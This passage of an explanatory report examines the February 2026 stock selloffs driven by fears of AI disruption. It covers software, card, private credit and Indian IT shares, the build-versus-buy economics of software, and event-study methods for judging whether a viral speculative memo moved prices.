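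| 10 February | Altruist's tax planning tool | Charles Schwab, Raymond James and LPL more than 7 percent each | ThinkAdvisor |
| 11 February | No clear trigger | Cushman & Wakefield 14 percent, CBRE and Jones Lang LaSalle 12 | Freund and Bonilla Ramos |
| 12 February | Algorhythm's freight announcement | Landstar 16 percent, C.H. Robinson 15; an index of trucking shares 6.6 | SupplyChainBrain |
| 20 February | Claude Code Security | Cloudflare just over 8 percent, CrowdStrike almost 8 | SiliconANGLE |

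### Why a company can lose its business and not just its staff

A company keeps the savings from automation only if its customers and rivals cannot use the same AI. If they can, its prices fall along with its costs. In InvestmentNews' *Altruist expands Hazel AI with tax planning capabilities*, Neil Sipes of Bloomberg Intelligence described this worry about wealth managers, that rivals would compete the savings away, fees would shrink and clients would move. Van Geelen's January case for the advertising group WPP rested on the wages automation would save, but shares in its American competitor Omnicom fell 11 percent on 3 February.

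Investors feared that software companies' customers might use AI to build their own software instead of buying it. Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar, who run the data company Palantir, told investors that AI now writes and manages business software well enough to make many subscription companies irrelevant. Fortune (2026) cited their argument as a cause of the selling on 3 February. Palantir sells AI software to large companies, so its executives stood to gain if people believed them.

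Investors also already worried that suppliers who charge per user would lose revenue when their customers cut staff, as ServiceNow does in the memo. Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026) quotes Jonathan McMullan, an analyst at the fund manager Schroders, giving this as one reason for the selling on 3 February. Suppose a supplier each year charges a client $1,000 for each of its 1,000 employees and spends $750,000 to serve it. If the client cuts its workforce by 15 percent, the supplier's revenue falls from $1 million to $850,000. Its costs hardly change, because the program still needs the same servers and engineers, so its profit falls from $250,000 to about $100,000. The supplier could charge for work done instead of for users, but it would have to persuade the client to accept the new bill.

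Brokers and other middlemen faced a threat from AI shopping agents like the memo's, which don't favor familiar companies. Insurify's app was a modest real example. It compares insurance rates for drivers using details of their car, credit history and driving record.

### What doubt about year ten costs today

None of these threats had done much to reported profits by February. They could still justify lower prices, especially for companies that investors expected to keep growing. Take a software company that should earn $4 a share next year, with profits growing 6 percent a year for ever, and investors who demand a return of 10 percent. For this company, the textbook share-price formula gives

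price = 4/(0.10 − 0.06) = $100

value of profits after year ten = 100 × (1.06/1.10)¹⁰ ≈ $69

If investors come to see a one-in-four chance that AI agents will wipe out all profits after year ten, the price should fall by a quarter of $69, to about $83. The company in the earlier example, with steady profits of $10 a share, gets only about $39 of its $100 price from profits after year ten, so the same doubt lowers its price to about $90. Both prices fall without anyone changing their forecast for the next decade, which is how ServiceNow could beat expectations and lose a tenth of its value on the same day.

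McMullan said that a "visibility premium", the extra that investors had paid for predictable subscription revenue, was eroding. On the figures above, the software fund's 22 percent fall would match a chance of about one in three that later profits disappear. But the fall does not prove that investors changed their minds so drastically. Lowering the expected growth rate from 6 to 5 percent cuts the price from $100 to $80, even if there is no risk of profits disappearing. Prices this sensitive to small changes in assumptions can fall a long way on modest news and recover just as easily.

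### The lenders behind the software companies

Private credit funds had lent heavily to software companies, and investors sold shares in the funds' managers as well as in the borrowers. On 3 February, shares in Ares, KKR and TPG each fell by more than 10 percent at one point. Blue Owl fell as much as 13 percent and closed lower for the ninth day in a row. Doubts about a company's profits in ten years can indirectly hurt a lender whose loan falls due in five, because companies often repay one loan by taking out another, and the next lender will ask whether the business has a future.

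Strategists at the bank UBS expected AI to increase defaults on low-rated debt, according to Choe. Ten days before the memo came out, they were already discussing a less likely but more damaging outcome, in which those defaults would make borrowing more expensive for everyone. That would include the technology giants borrowing to pay for AI, and so would undercut the AI boom.

Blue Owl (2026) then gave investors a more immediate reason to worry. On Wednesday 18 February it announced that three of its funds would sell $1.4 billion of loans, and that one of the three, Blue Owl Capital Corporation II, would no longer offer to buy back investors' shares every quarter. The fund would instead pay all its investors in proportion to their holdings, as borrowers repaid their loans or the fund sold them. It had suspended the buybacks in November 2025 and had said it would resume them, according to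 Morningstar's *Blue Owl offers a harsh lesson for semiliquid fund investors*.

The first payment would be about 30 percent of the fund's value, six times what the fund had planned to spend on buybacks that quarter. Investors as a group would therefore get more cash at first, but anyone who wanted all of their money back could no longer ask for it and might wait years. Blue Owl's own shares fell 5.9 percent on Thursday, and those of Apollo, Blackstone and KKR also fell, according to Bloomberg Law's *Asset Manager Shares Sink as Blue Owl Curbs Fund Redemptions* (2026).

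It is unclear how much of this episode was about AI. Four pension and insurance investors bought the loans at 99.7 percent of face value, and software was the largest industry represented in the loans, at 13 percent. That price does not suggest panic, although Blue Owl chose which loans to sell. Later withdrawal requests point more clearly to concern about technology. In the first quarter of 2026, investors in Blue Owl's technology fund asked to cash out 40.7 percent of their shares, compared with 21.9 percent at its much larger general fund, and Blue Owl limited withdrawals from both. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Owl BDCs Impose Caps After Facing 41%, 22% Requests to Exit* (2026) called the surge unprecedented among major firms in the market.

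### The case that the selling was indiscriminate

Many analysts thought at the time that investors were selling before they had thought things through. The triggers were often minor. Algorhythm's quarterly sales were below $2 million, while C.H. Robinson is one of the largest freight brokers in America. Insurify had launched its app on 3 February, six days before insurance brokers' shares fell. When property companies' shares dropped, Brendan Lynch of Barclays agreed that AI might reduce demand for offices, but added that this "hasn't changed since yesterday".

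Several of the products also did not compete with the companies whose shares fell. Insurify's app sells car insurance to individuals, whereas the big brokers earn most of their money from businesses. Giorgos Zacharia, one of Insurify's chief executives, told S&P Global that the reaction was possibly an "overreaction". Anthropic's code scanner finds faults in code before release and does not stop an intruder who is already inside a company's network. Barclays said that the scanner did not compete with any of the cybersecurity businesses the bank covered, according to Stocktwits' *Why Did CRWD, OKTA, NET, PANW And Other Cyber Security Stocks Fall* (2026).

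The selling was somewhat selective, though. JFrog, whose business is much closer to code scanning than CrowdStrike's, fell about three times as far. *Claude Code Security Causes A SaaS-pocalypse In Cybersecurity*, from the research firm Forrester, described the reaction as both accurate and overreaching. On 12 February, Walmart and McDonald's rose, and Equinix, which runs data centres, gained 10.4 percent. Investors were separating industries that AI might harm from those it might help or leave alone, but they were much worse at telling companies within an industry apart. Ariel Rosa of Citigroup doubted that the former karaoke company would disrupt trucking, but thought it fairly likely that somebody eventually would.

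Another objection was that investors were contradicting themselves. They were selling shares in software companies because AI was too powerful, and in Microsoft and Amazon because AI might never repay its cost. Julia Wang of Nomura said that both fears could not be true at once, as Wittenstein and Vlastelica (2026) report in *A stock market doom loop is hitting everything that touches AI*. But both could be true if several companies sell agents of similar quality, because competition may keep an agent cheap enough to ruin a software supplier while earning little for the company that built it. Wittenstein and Vlastelica's comparison with early 2025, when shares plunged over the Chinese AI company DeepSeek and later recovered, is more telling.

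### Do customers build instead of buy?

Investors feared that customers would use coding agents to write their own programs instead of buying them from software companies. Klotz (2026) argues in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited* that these investors were focusing on the smaller part of the cost. By a common rule of thumb, 60 to 80 percent of a program's lifetime cost comes from running, repairing and changing it after the first version is written. Even if agents wrote that version for free, a company would save only 20 to 40 percent. Agents also help with maintenance, but somebody still has to check their work and answer for failures. Suppliers can use the same agents to improve their own products.

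Klotz concludes that building software makes most sense for simple utilities and for programs that set a company apart from its competitors. Klotz expects companies mostly to keep buying systems that regulators inspect or that the whole business depends on, such as accounting and personnel records. SAP's main products are such systems, so by this reasoning its customers are among the least likely to leave. Klotz weighs arguments and does not measure what companies did, and the paper's assessment of the agents dates from spring 2026.

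Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, set out the comparison as two sums. With constant monthly costs over T months, they come to:

cost of buying = T × p + I + A + S

cost of building = B + V + M + T × (h + m) + F

A buyer pays the monthly price p, plus the costs of connecting the product to other systems (I), administering it (A) and being locked in to the supplier (S). A builder pays to write the program (B), check it (V) and switch to it (M), pays for hosting (h) and maintenance (m) every month, and bears the expected cost of failures (F). Better agents clearly reduce B. The whole argument depends on whether they also reduce V, m and F, a question Malo and colleagues leave open.

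If a company pays $100,000 a year for a program, it spends $500,000 over five years. Writing its own would have cost $250,000, and running it $90,000 a year, for a five-year total of $700,000. If AI agents cut the cost of writing by 90 percent, the total drops to $475,000 and building becomes cheaper than buying. The supplier can keep the customer by lowering its price by slightly more than 5 percent, but it then loses income even though the customer has built nothing. Malo and colleagues also expect the option to build to put pressure on prices before suppliers lose sales.

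Some companies have started to build software with coding agents instead of buying it. Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026), in *The state of AI in 2026*, surveyed 1,719 people for the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Of these, 32 percent worked for organisations that had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it with coding agents. The share was 41 percent in technology companies and 17 percent in the public and social sector. These figures count a company that builds one small feature the same as one that replaces its entire accounting system. The survey does not report how much money suppliers lost.

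American national accounts show no such shift. Malo and colleagues report that packaged software rose from 46.3 percent of all software investment in 2022 to 49.6 percent in 2025, while software that companies wrote for themselves fell from 14.0 to 13.3 percent. These figures are weaker evidence against the fear than they look, because they end before the scare trade began and because government statisticians value in-house software by what companies pay their developers. If the same developers used agents to write three times as much software, the recorded value would not change.

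A survey of software developers helps to reconcile the two findings. Among 13,338 who build software for their own organisations, 77.3 percent write small scripts and 63 percent make tools for their team, but only 18.6 percent said they were replacing products from paid suppliers. Much of what they build therefore seems to be software that nobody would have bought. Agents also cost money to run, and in July EY (2026) found that most of the senior executives it surveyed were reconsidering their approach to AI because of the price of tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge. Many of the executives were still developing custom software in-house.

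The boldest attempt at replacement so far is the Craft suite, a free set of 12 programs modelled on products such as Photoshop, Excel and AutoCAD. Its developers, working with AI agents, wrote more than 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days in autumn 2026. They estimate that the typical program is about half ready for real work.

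## What fell on 23 February 2026, and how much of it was due to the memo?

The S&P 500 closed 1.04 percent lower on Monday 23 February 2026, at 6,837.75. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which follows 30 large American companies, lost 821.91 points, or 1.66 percent, and the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite lost 1.13 percent, based on the index levels in WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026). The S&P 500 had fallen further, by 1.6 percent, on 12 February. Monday was unusual mainly because shares in card companies, which the AI scare trade had largely spared until then, were among those that fell most.

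The memo was probably the main reason shares in card companies and DoorDash fell. It probably contributed less to the fall in the wider market, where its effect is hard to measure because investors were also reacting to a new tariff, an announcement by Anthropic and trouble at private credit funds.

### What fell and what rose

Most of the closing figures below come from Briefing.com's report *AI-disruption fears send major averages lower* (2026). The figure for DoorDash's fall comes from Hwang, who reports Bloomberg's figures in the Korean outlet DigitalToday, and the figure for Mastercard's fall comes from Wealth Professional's *Stocks discover there is no "Liberation Day" from tariffs or AI risk*.

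| Company | Fall on 23 February | Does the memo name it? | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| KKR | 8.9 percent | Yes | Strain in private credit |
| Capital One | 8.8 percent | Yes | None obvious |
| American Express | 7.2 percent | Yes | None obvious |
| DoorDash | More than 6 percent | Yes | None obvious |
| Mastercard | Nearly 6 percent | Yes | None obvious |
| Blue Owl | 3.4 percent | Yes | Strain in private credit |
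| IBM | 13.1 percent | No | Anthropic's post on old code |
| Datadog | 11.3 percent | No | Earlier selling of software shares |
| CrowdStrike | 9.8 percent | No | Anthropic's code scanner, launched on Friday |
| Expedia | 7.4 percent | No, but travel booking sites suffer in it | Large gains the week before |
| Ares | 7.0 percent | No | Strain in private credit |

Articles written before the market closed often give different numbers. American Express was down 8.15 percent shortly after noon, according to *Payment stocks slide on disruption fears* (2026), but had recovered a little by the close.

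Some press coverage also mixed up the two halves of this table. Small (2026) wrote in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* that many stocks named in the memo had "tanked", then listed Datadog, CrowdStrike, Zscaler and IBM, none of which the memo mentions. The Dow's 822-point fall is easy to misread in the same way. The index adds up share prices, so a $1 change in any member's share price moves it by about six points. IBM's shares fell by $33.78 and American Express's by $24.94, so the two account for roughly 350 of the 822 points. More than half of those 350 points came from IBM, which is not in the memo.

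Shares in makers of consumer staples, such as food and household goods, rose 1.5 percent, healthcare shares 1.2 percent and utilities 0.7 percent. Walmart gained 2.3 percent. Gold rose more than 2 percent, and the yield on ten-year government debt fell from 4.08 to 4.03 percent as investors bought bonds. Sosnick (2026) pointed out in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* that AI seems unlikely to disrupt healthcare or groceries, and that utilities profit from AI's demand for power. But investors buy these shares on most bad days, whatever the news. The healthcare gain also came partly from the drug maker Eli Lilly, which rose 4.9 percent after its competitor Novo Nordisk reported disappointing results for a weight-loss drug.

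Chip makers fell that day, according to Sosnick, although they are winners in the memo, with record revenue even in 2028. Investors were therefore not simply trading on the scenario as Citrini wrote it.

### The tariff, the COBOL post and private credit

Reporters and analysts disagreed about the cause from the start. DePorre (2026), in *'Global Intelligence Crisis' Takes the Market Down*, called the memo the primary reason for the selling. Choe (2026), in *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs*, the Associated Press's closing report, put the tariff first and AI second and did not mention Citrini. Neither did Cingari (2026), in *Banks, Asset Manager Stocks Plunge On Private Credit Panic*. By Wednesday Bloomberg was more cautious than DePorre, suggesting that "a self-published work of fiction" may have been one of several causes of the fall, which would be a first.

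The tariff news began on Friday 20 February, when the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs on imports from around the world. Shares rose. The same day, Trump announced a 10 percent global tariff under a different law, which limited it to 150 days unless Congress extended it. He raised the rate to 15 percent on Saturday. On Monday morning he threatened further tariffs on countries that tried to reopen their trade deals, and the European Parliament paused its approval of the EU's trade deal with the United States.

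Some of Monday's falls look like reactions to this. Williams-Sonoma, which imports much of the furniture and kitchenware it sells, lost 6 percent, the clothing company Lululemon 4.9 percent and Nike 3.6 percent. The packaging makers Smurfit Westrock and International Paper fell about 7 and 6 percent for the opposite reason, because investors feared that cheaper imports would force them to lower prices. Analysts at Jefferies thought Nike would gain, because tariffs would be lower overall than before the ruling. Investors evidently disagreed about what the new tariff meant, and such uncertainty can lower share prices in general. But it does not explain why American Express fell twice as far as Nike, or why a fund of American software shares fell 4.7 percent.

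Anthropic's announcement concerned COBOL, a programming language from the 1950s that many banks, airlines and government agencies still use. Anthropic's *COBOL Modernization with AI* (2026) estimates that COBOL handles 95 percent of American cash machine transactions. Few programmers can still read COBOL, and much of the code has no reliable documentation, so companies have kept old systems running because finding out what they did cost too much. In the post, dated 23 February, Anthropic said that its coding agent Claude Code could do much of this work by tracing how the parts of a system depend on one another and documenting what each does. Companies could then, it said, modernise their systems "in quarters instead of years".

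heise online's *AI to help modernize COBOL systems* explains that IBM makes most of the large computers that run COBOL and earns a significant part of its revenue from them. IBM's shares had their worst day since October 2000, and their loss for February reached 27 percent, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's COBOL Bet Shakes Mainframe Economics*. The memo contains nothing about IBM, COBOL or mainframes, so IBM's fall is poor evidence that the memo moved prices. Still, the fall looks large for a reaction to a five-minute blog post about a use of Claude Code that Anthropic had already promoted. The memo might have deepened it by making investors more nervous, but nobody can separate that effect from the nervousness of the previous three weeks.

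Investors had been selling shares of private credit fund managers since the week before, when Blue Owl ended regular buybacks at one of its funds. According to Cingari, Blackstone had fallen 16 percent in three trading days by early Monday afternoon, including 6.7 percent on Monday. It must have lost about 10 percent on Thursday and Friday, before the memo existed. KKR, which fell more on Monday than any other company named in the memo, was on its way to its worst month since 2015.

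The memo and the private credit news also gave investors the same reason to sell, since both concerned loans to software companies whose customers might leave. An investor who sold KKR on Monday could have been thinking of Blue Owl's fund, the insurers in Citrini's memo, or both.

### Did the named companies fall further than similar ones?

If the memo moved prices by naming particular companies, those companies should have fallen further than competitors it left out. This did not happen among software companies. Around midday, ServiceNow was down 4.3 percent and Salesforce 5.3 percent, according to Deep News' *Software and Payment Stocks Decline in U.S. Market*. *Stocks face broad weakness amid AI-disruption fears, spike in volatility* (2026) reported that the software fund was down 5 percent at 1.10 pm, so the two named companies did about as badly as software companies in general. ServiceNow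 is one of the most prominent companies in the memo, but Datadog and CrowdStrike, which the memo never mentions, were each down about 10 percent.

The difference between companies the memo names and those it does not was hardly larger among fund managers. At about 1 pm, Apollo was down 6.6 percent, Blackstone 6.7 percent and KKR 8.3 percent, while Ares, which the memo does not name, was down 6.3 percent. Of these companies, Apollo suffers the most in the memo's scenario, but KKR fell further on the day. Expedia, which the memo does not name, fell more than DoorDash, the memo's "poster child".

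A comparison for the card companies is harder to find, because Citrini named nearly all the big ones. PayPal would be an obvious choice, but its shares rose 5.7 percent after reports of a possible takeover, according to Opening Bell Daily. JPMorgan Chase, a large card issuer that the memo leaves out, was down 4.5 percent at about 1 pm, when American Express was down 7.4 percent. But JPMorgan has many other businesses, so its shares would be expected to fall less even if investors had worried equally about every card in the country.

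These comparisons suggest that being named in the memo made little difference to a company's share price. They are much weaker evidence that the memo had no effect, because its argument covers whole types of business. An investor who believed the passage on travel booking sites would have sold Expedia whether or not the memo named it. The memo might therefore have lowered the share prices of named and unnamed companies alike, and a comparison of the two groups would miss that effect.

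The kinds of business that fell are more informative. Sosnick wrote that on Monday investors added Visa, Mastercard, Capital One and other financial companies to the groups they had sold since the scare trade began. In the earlier episodes, investors had usually reacted to a new product from an AI company or a startup. No one launched a product on Monday that threatened card payments or food delivery, but a widely read memo had just discussed both industries at length.

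The reasons commentators gave also resemble the memo's. *Payment stocks slide on disruption fears* reports that investors worried AI would displace many office workers, who would then spend less on travel, entertainment and luxury goods, and that American Express would suffer most because its customers are affluent. It says investors did not doubt the future of electronic payments. Their worry is the memo's displacement spiral applied to one company. The report does not mention the memo's other threat to card companies, AI agents that avoid card fees by paying in stablecoins.

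The order of the falls also matches the memo fairly closely. In the memo, American Express suffers more than Mastercard, and Visa recovers part of its loss. On Monday, American Express lost 7.2 percent, Mastercard nearly 6 and Visa more than 4. Capital One does not fit, since it lost more than American Express though it has a smaller part in the memo. Much of this order could also have a simpler explanation. Any fear of a recession would hit lenders such as American Express and Capital One harder, because they lose money when customers cannot repay, whereas Visa and Mastercard only process payments. But the tariff had been public for as long as the memo, and the other reports of the day contain little that would make investors suddenly fear a recession among well-paid professionals.

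DoorDash did not dispute the memo's premise. Hwang reports that its co-founder Andy Fang wrote on X that he was confident shopping agents would change the industry and that the industry would have to adapt. Hwang also quotes Thomas George, a portfolio manager at Grizzle Investment Management, who thought the memo would make holders of the named shares less sure of them, even if its worst case never happened.

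Even a large effect on the companies the memo names would explain only part of the market's fall. The companies it portrays as threatened make up very roughly 4 percent of the S&P 500 by value. If the memo had caused all of them to fall by 6 percent, the index would have lost about 0.24 percent, less than a quarter of what it lost on Monday. The memo could have caused most of the fall only if it also led investors to sell shares in many companies it does not name.

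### Why did the market open flat?

Citrini published the memo on Sunday, and the American stock market opened at 9.30 on Monday morning, New York time. Investors who read the memo that day and concluded that American companies were worth less had no reason to wait before selling. They could even have sold overnight using futures, which are contracts on the future level of an index and trade while the stock market is closed. Overnight, futures fell enough to reverse Friday's gains, but they recovered some of the loss before the market opened. The S&P 500 then opened roughly flat and rose briefly.

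It fell steadily for the rest of the morning. By 12.05 pm it was down 71.55 points, and it ended the day down 71.76. So nearly all of the fall happened in about two and a half hours, and none of it at the opening, when prices usually adjust to weekend news.

The flat opening counts equally against the memo and the 15 percent tariff as causes, since Trump had announced the tariff the day before Citrini published. It fits better with news that arrived on Monday, such as Trump's further threats and Anthropic's post. The post can explain IBM's fall and perhaps some selling of other technology shares, but hardly the fall in American Express, since cheaper upgrades of old computer systems should help a company that runs them.

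The memo could also have had a delayed effect. It runs to about 7,000 words and reached many investors through colleagues and news reports on Monday morning. Sosnick, who had worked in markets for years, had never heard of Citrini before that day. At least some of the news coverage came too late to have started the decline. Fortune's long summary appeared at 11.30, when shares had already been falling for much of the morning, and by then journalists may have been explaining the fall as much as spreading the idea behind it. To tell these possibilities apart, someone would have to compare minute-by-minute prices of card and software shares with the times when the memo spread and Anthropic published its post.

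### Indian IT shares on Monday and Tuesday

The memo's effect is easier to isolate in India. The memo names three Indian IT companies, TCS, Infosys and Wipro, and describes clients cancelling their contracts. Monday's trading in Mumbai ended at 5 am New York time, after Citrini had published the memo but before American shares fell and almost certainly before Anthropic published its COBOL post. A large fall in Indian IT shares during that session would have been hard to blame on the American fall or the COBOL post.

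The Nifty IT index, which follows ten Indian IT companies, lost only 1.42 percent, while the broader Nifty 50 rose 0.55 percent, according to Business Standard's *Quick Wrap* (2026). Even this small fall had another explanation. Prakash's *End up; US tariff uncertainty caps gains, IT falls* (2026) reports that Jefferies had just downgraded six Indian IT companies because it expected AI to shrink part of their business. The index had also fallen on each of the previous three trading days. Infosys lost 1.8 percent and TCS only 0.4 percent, according to Thapliyal's *Infosys, HCL Tech, TCS, Tech Mahindra* (2026). TCS fell this little even though the memo predicted trouble for the company and Jefferies had cut its target price for the shares by a third.

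On Tuesday, after the fall in New York, the Nifty IT index lost 4.7 percent and closed at its lowest level since August 2023. Prakash (2026), in *Nifty 50 falls over 1% on tariff worries, AI jitters*, cited media reports that attributed the American selling to the COBOL post and the memo. TCS, Infosys and Wipro, which the memo names, fell 3 to 7 percent, but so did HCL Technologies and Tech Mahindra, which it does not name.

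The memo by itself therefore had little visible effect on the Indian companies it describes, although anyone could have read it by then. Shares fell further on Tuesday, but it is unclear whether Indian investors had by then heard of the memo, were worried about COBOL, which Indian IT companies maintain for many banks and insurers, or were simply following New York. Few people in Mumbai may also have noticed an American newsletter until its supposed effect on American shares made the news. If so, the memo needed publicity, as well as readers who happened to find it, to have much effect, which would also fit the slow start in New York.

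Indian IT shares were already having a bad month. By Tuesday they had lost 21 percent, or $68.5 billion in market value, since the start of February, according to *IT rout drags Indian markets* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Financial Express.

### The rest of the week

The S&P 500 rose 0.8 percent on Tuesday, recovering nearly three quarters of Monday's loss (Choe, 2026, *The AI love-hate trade roars*). Another 0.8 percent rise on Wednesday erased the rest of the fall that had made the memo famous (Choe, 2026, *Reality of Nvidia earnings beat wipes out Monday's spooked stock swoon*).

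Some of the companies that had fallen most recovered more slowly than the market. The Edge Singapore reported that American Express and Mastercard were still falling during Tuesday's trading while the market rose. AssetMarketCap, a less reliable source, reported that by the afternoon American Express had steadied, Visa was flat, Mastercard was up 0.5 percent and Capital One was up about 4 percent. If those numbers are right, Capital One was still about 5 percent below its price on the Friday before the memo, and the other three had recovered almost none of their losses.

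A fall that reverses at once suggests that investors panicked or had to sell, whereas a lasting one suggests that they changed their minds about what companies were worth. The slow recovery of card companies therefore fits the idea that the memo gave some investors a new worry about them. But one day is very little evidence, and IBM also recovered slowly, even though the memo did not cause its fall. IBM rose 2.7 percent on Tuesday, according to Newsday (2026), but was still almost 11 percent below Friday's price. Blue Owl, by contrast, gained 2.8 percent and had nearly made up Monday's loss.

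New events soon made the memo's effect even harder to isolate. According to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update*, investors bought software shares on Tuesday partly because of news that existing office programs would work with Claude Cowork. Three weeks earlier, investors had sold these shares because of plug-ins for the same product. Meta agreed to a very large chip deal with AMD, and on Wednesday Nvidia led the market up. The S&P 500 lost 0.9 percent over February, which S&P Global's *S&P 500 dips 0.9% in February* (2026) attributed to fears of AI disruption and changes in tariff policy.

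### How an event study works

Economists usually measure the effect of news on share prices with an event study. They estimate how a company's shares would have moved without the news and subtract this from how they did move. The difference is the abnormal return, the part of the price change that the share's usual relation to a benchmark does not explain:

abnormal return = R − (α + β × M)

R is the share's return on the day and M is the return of the benchmark, often a stock market index. The researcher estimates α and β from an earlier period, typically several months of daily prices ending a few weeks before the event. α is the share's average daily return when the benchmark does not move, and β measures how strongly the share responds to the benchmark's moves. The researcher can also add up the abnormal returns of several days to get a cumulative abnormal return, which allows for news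 that leaks early or that investors absorb slowly.

If American Express has an α of zero and a β of 1.2, its shares would normally fall 1.2 percent when the S&P 500 falls 1 percent. The index fell 1.04 percent on Monday, so the expected fall for American Express would be about 1.25 percent. Its shares fell 7.2 percent, which leaves an abnormal return of about −5.95 percent. If they usually differ from the prediction by about 1.5 percentage points a day, a gap four times as large is very unlikely to be chance.

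Such a calculation shows that American Express shares moved unusually, but not why. The abnormal return includes the effects of all the news that moved the shares differently from the benchmark that day. Researchers address this by studying many companies that had the same kind of news on different dates, so that unrelated events roughly cancel out. That method doesn't work here because Citrini published its memo only once, on a weekend full of other news.

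### Gong's study of 31 companies

The nearest thing to a measurement is a small event study of Anthropic's announcements about what its AI can do. It appears in Gong's *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), which is mostly a theory of how AI agents might change finance. Gong divides 31 companies into three groups. Eight are suppliers that earn money from maintaining or modernising old computer systems, including IBM, Accenture and Oracle. Sixteen are financial companies that may depend on such systems, including JPMorgan, American Express and Capital One. The other seven are large software and infrastructure companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, ServiceNow and Salesforce. This last group's average return is the benchmark.

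Gong centres the main test on 24 February, as the date when news of the COBOL tool had clearly spread. Over the three trading days from 23 to 25 February, the suppliers had an average abnormal return of −6.39 percent and the financial companies one of −2.61 percent. Gong also reports results for two other periods. Subtracting the return for 24 and 25 February from the three-day figure leaves the return for Monday alone:

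| Group | 23 February alone | 23 to 25 February | 19 to 27 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of legacy technology | −5.47 percent | −6.39 percent | −7.63 percent |
| Financial companies | −2.87 percent | −2.61 percent | −4.80 percent |

Almost all of the three-day effect therefore came on 23 February, the first day American investors could trade on the memo. IBM's 13.1 percent fall lowered the eight suppliers' average by at most 1.6 points, so it cannot explain the group's result by itself.

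The financial companies are more relevant to judging the memo's effect. Cheaper COBOL modernisation threatens the companies that sell it but should save banks and insurers money. Gong therefore expected suppliers to do worse than their customers, and they did. But the customers also did worse than the benchmark, even though the COBOL post should, if anything, have helped them. Gong also scored each company by how often its official filings use terms such as "COBOL" and "mainframe", and higher scores had no clear connection with larger falls. Something other than the COBOL post was probably lowering financial share prices.

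The memo is one possible cause, but Gong's figures cannot isolate its effect. The paper sets out to measure the effect of Anthropic's announcements, and its three-day period also includes the first trading day after the memo, the reaction to the tariff and the continuing trouble in private credit. The financial group includes two companies the memo names, American Express and Capital One. Their losses add up to about 16 percent, which, averaged over the group's sixteen companies, accounts for at most one percentage point of its fall on Monday. Most of the rest must have come from companies the memo does not name.

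The memo probably affected the benchmark too. It mentions two of the seven benchmark companies, ServiceNow and Salesforce, and trading in the seven was roughly a quarter heavier than normal over the three days. *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), from the economic consultancy Brattle, describes how news about one company can move the shares of others, including those in the benchmark, and so make an abnormal return too large or too small. If the memo lowered the benchmark by 3 percent and American Express by 7 percent, a study with a β of 1 would attribute only 4 percentage points of American Express's fall to the memo.

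Gong's result for another date is a further reason for caution. Around 5 March, when Anthropic published a report on AI and jobs, the same financial companies had an abnormal return of −3.06 percent, slightly worse than in the week of the memo. Bank shares evidently diverge from software shares by this much for various reasons. Gong's standard errors (estimates of how far chance alone might move a result) make the February figure look very precise, at −2.61 percent give or take about 0.6. But banks tend to rise and fall together, so sixteen banks hit by the same news provide much less evidence than sixteen independent cases would. Gong calls the exercise exploratory and makes no claim about the memo.

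### Why volatile weeks mislead event studies

Even a study designed around the memo would face a problem that Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu (2025), in *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies*, analyse in general. The prediction of what a share would have done without the news is only as good as the model behind it, and every such model leaves something out. Suppose that a share responds to the market and also, with strength b, to a second influence S that the model omits. The calculated abnormal return is then

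true effect of the news + b × S

The mistake hardly matters on a quiet day, when S is close to zero, but on 23 February the fund of software shares fell 4.7 percent. If payment companies had come to move partly with software companies, so that b was 0.5, the model would wrongly add 2.35 points to the apparent effect of the memo. Correcting for this would shrink the abnormal return in the American Express example from −5.95 percent to −3.6 percent. A β estimated from the previous autumn could easily not reflect such a link, because it was only in late January that investors started to sell one industry after another for fear of AI.

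Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu show how serious this can be with a well-known study of the 2008 financial crisis, which found that shares in companies connected to the incoming Treasury Secretary rose sharply on news of his appointment. On several of the days the study covered, share prices moved by more than 6 percent. The effect disappeared when Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu repeated the test with synthetic controls, which are mixtures of other shares weighted to closely track the connected companies before the news. For companies joining the S&P 500, which happens on many scattered dates, the simple and more elaborate methods gave much the same short-run result.

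The memo resembles the 2008 case more than the other. It is a single event, and its timing was not random, because Van Geelen wrote it to make sense of falls in software, payment and private equity shares that had already begun. Those shares might have kept falling the next week even if he had published nothing. Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu warn that when the timing of an event depends on market conditions, the usual method mixes the effect of the event with that of the conditions. A 1 percent fall in the S&P 500 is far milder than the swings of 2008, but the software and financial shares at issue here moved several times as much as the index.

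Synthetic controls would only partly solve the problem, because they need shares that the event did not affect. The memo describes harm to software, shopping, payments, lending, housing and government revenue, so an investor who believed it had reason to buy or sell shares in all but a few American companies. Nobody appears to have published an event study of the memo. The most promising approach would be to track the shares of card and delivery companies minute by minute on Monday morning, since neither Anthropic's post nor Blue Owl's fund gave investors much reason to sell them.

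## How can a story with no new facts move share prices?

In the textbook account, share prices already reflect public information, so only news should move them. The memo contained almost no news. Krugman wrote that it "brought no new facts to the table", and its real figures, such as the size of the private credit market and the price of the Zendesk buyout, were public long before 22 February.

Economists have several explanations for how a story with no new facts could lead people to sell. All of them describe narrative-driven trading, which means buying or selling because a story has changed how investors interpret known facts or how they expect others to act. The explanations differ on which shares should fall, how soon and for how long, so the events of that week can provide evidence for or against each one.

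### A crash that seems slightly more likely

A share price is partly an average over possible futures. An investor who comes to think a crash slightly more likely will pay slightly less, even if she still expects no crash. In the memo, the S&P 500 stands at about 4,960 in June 2028, which is 28.2 percent below its close of 6,909.51 on Friday 20 February 2026. Suppose that investors gave this outcome no chance at all before they read the memo. To explain the whole of Monday's 1.04 percent fall, its probability would have to rise by

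1.04/28.2 ≈ 0.037, or about 3.7 percentage points

So the memo could move share prices even if investors didn't believe it. They only had to stop ignoring the scenario and give it a chance of about one in 27 (roughly 4 percent), well below the 10 to 15 percent that van Geelen gave it himself.

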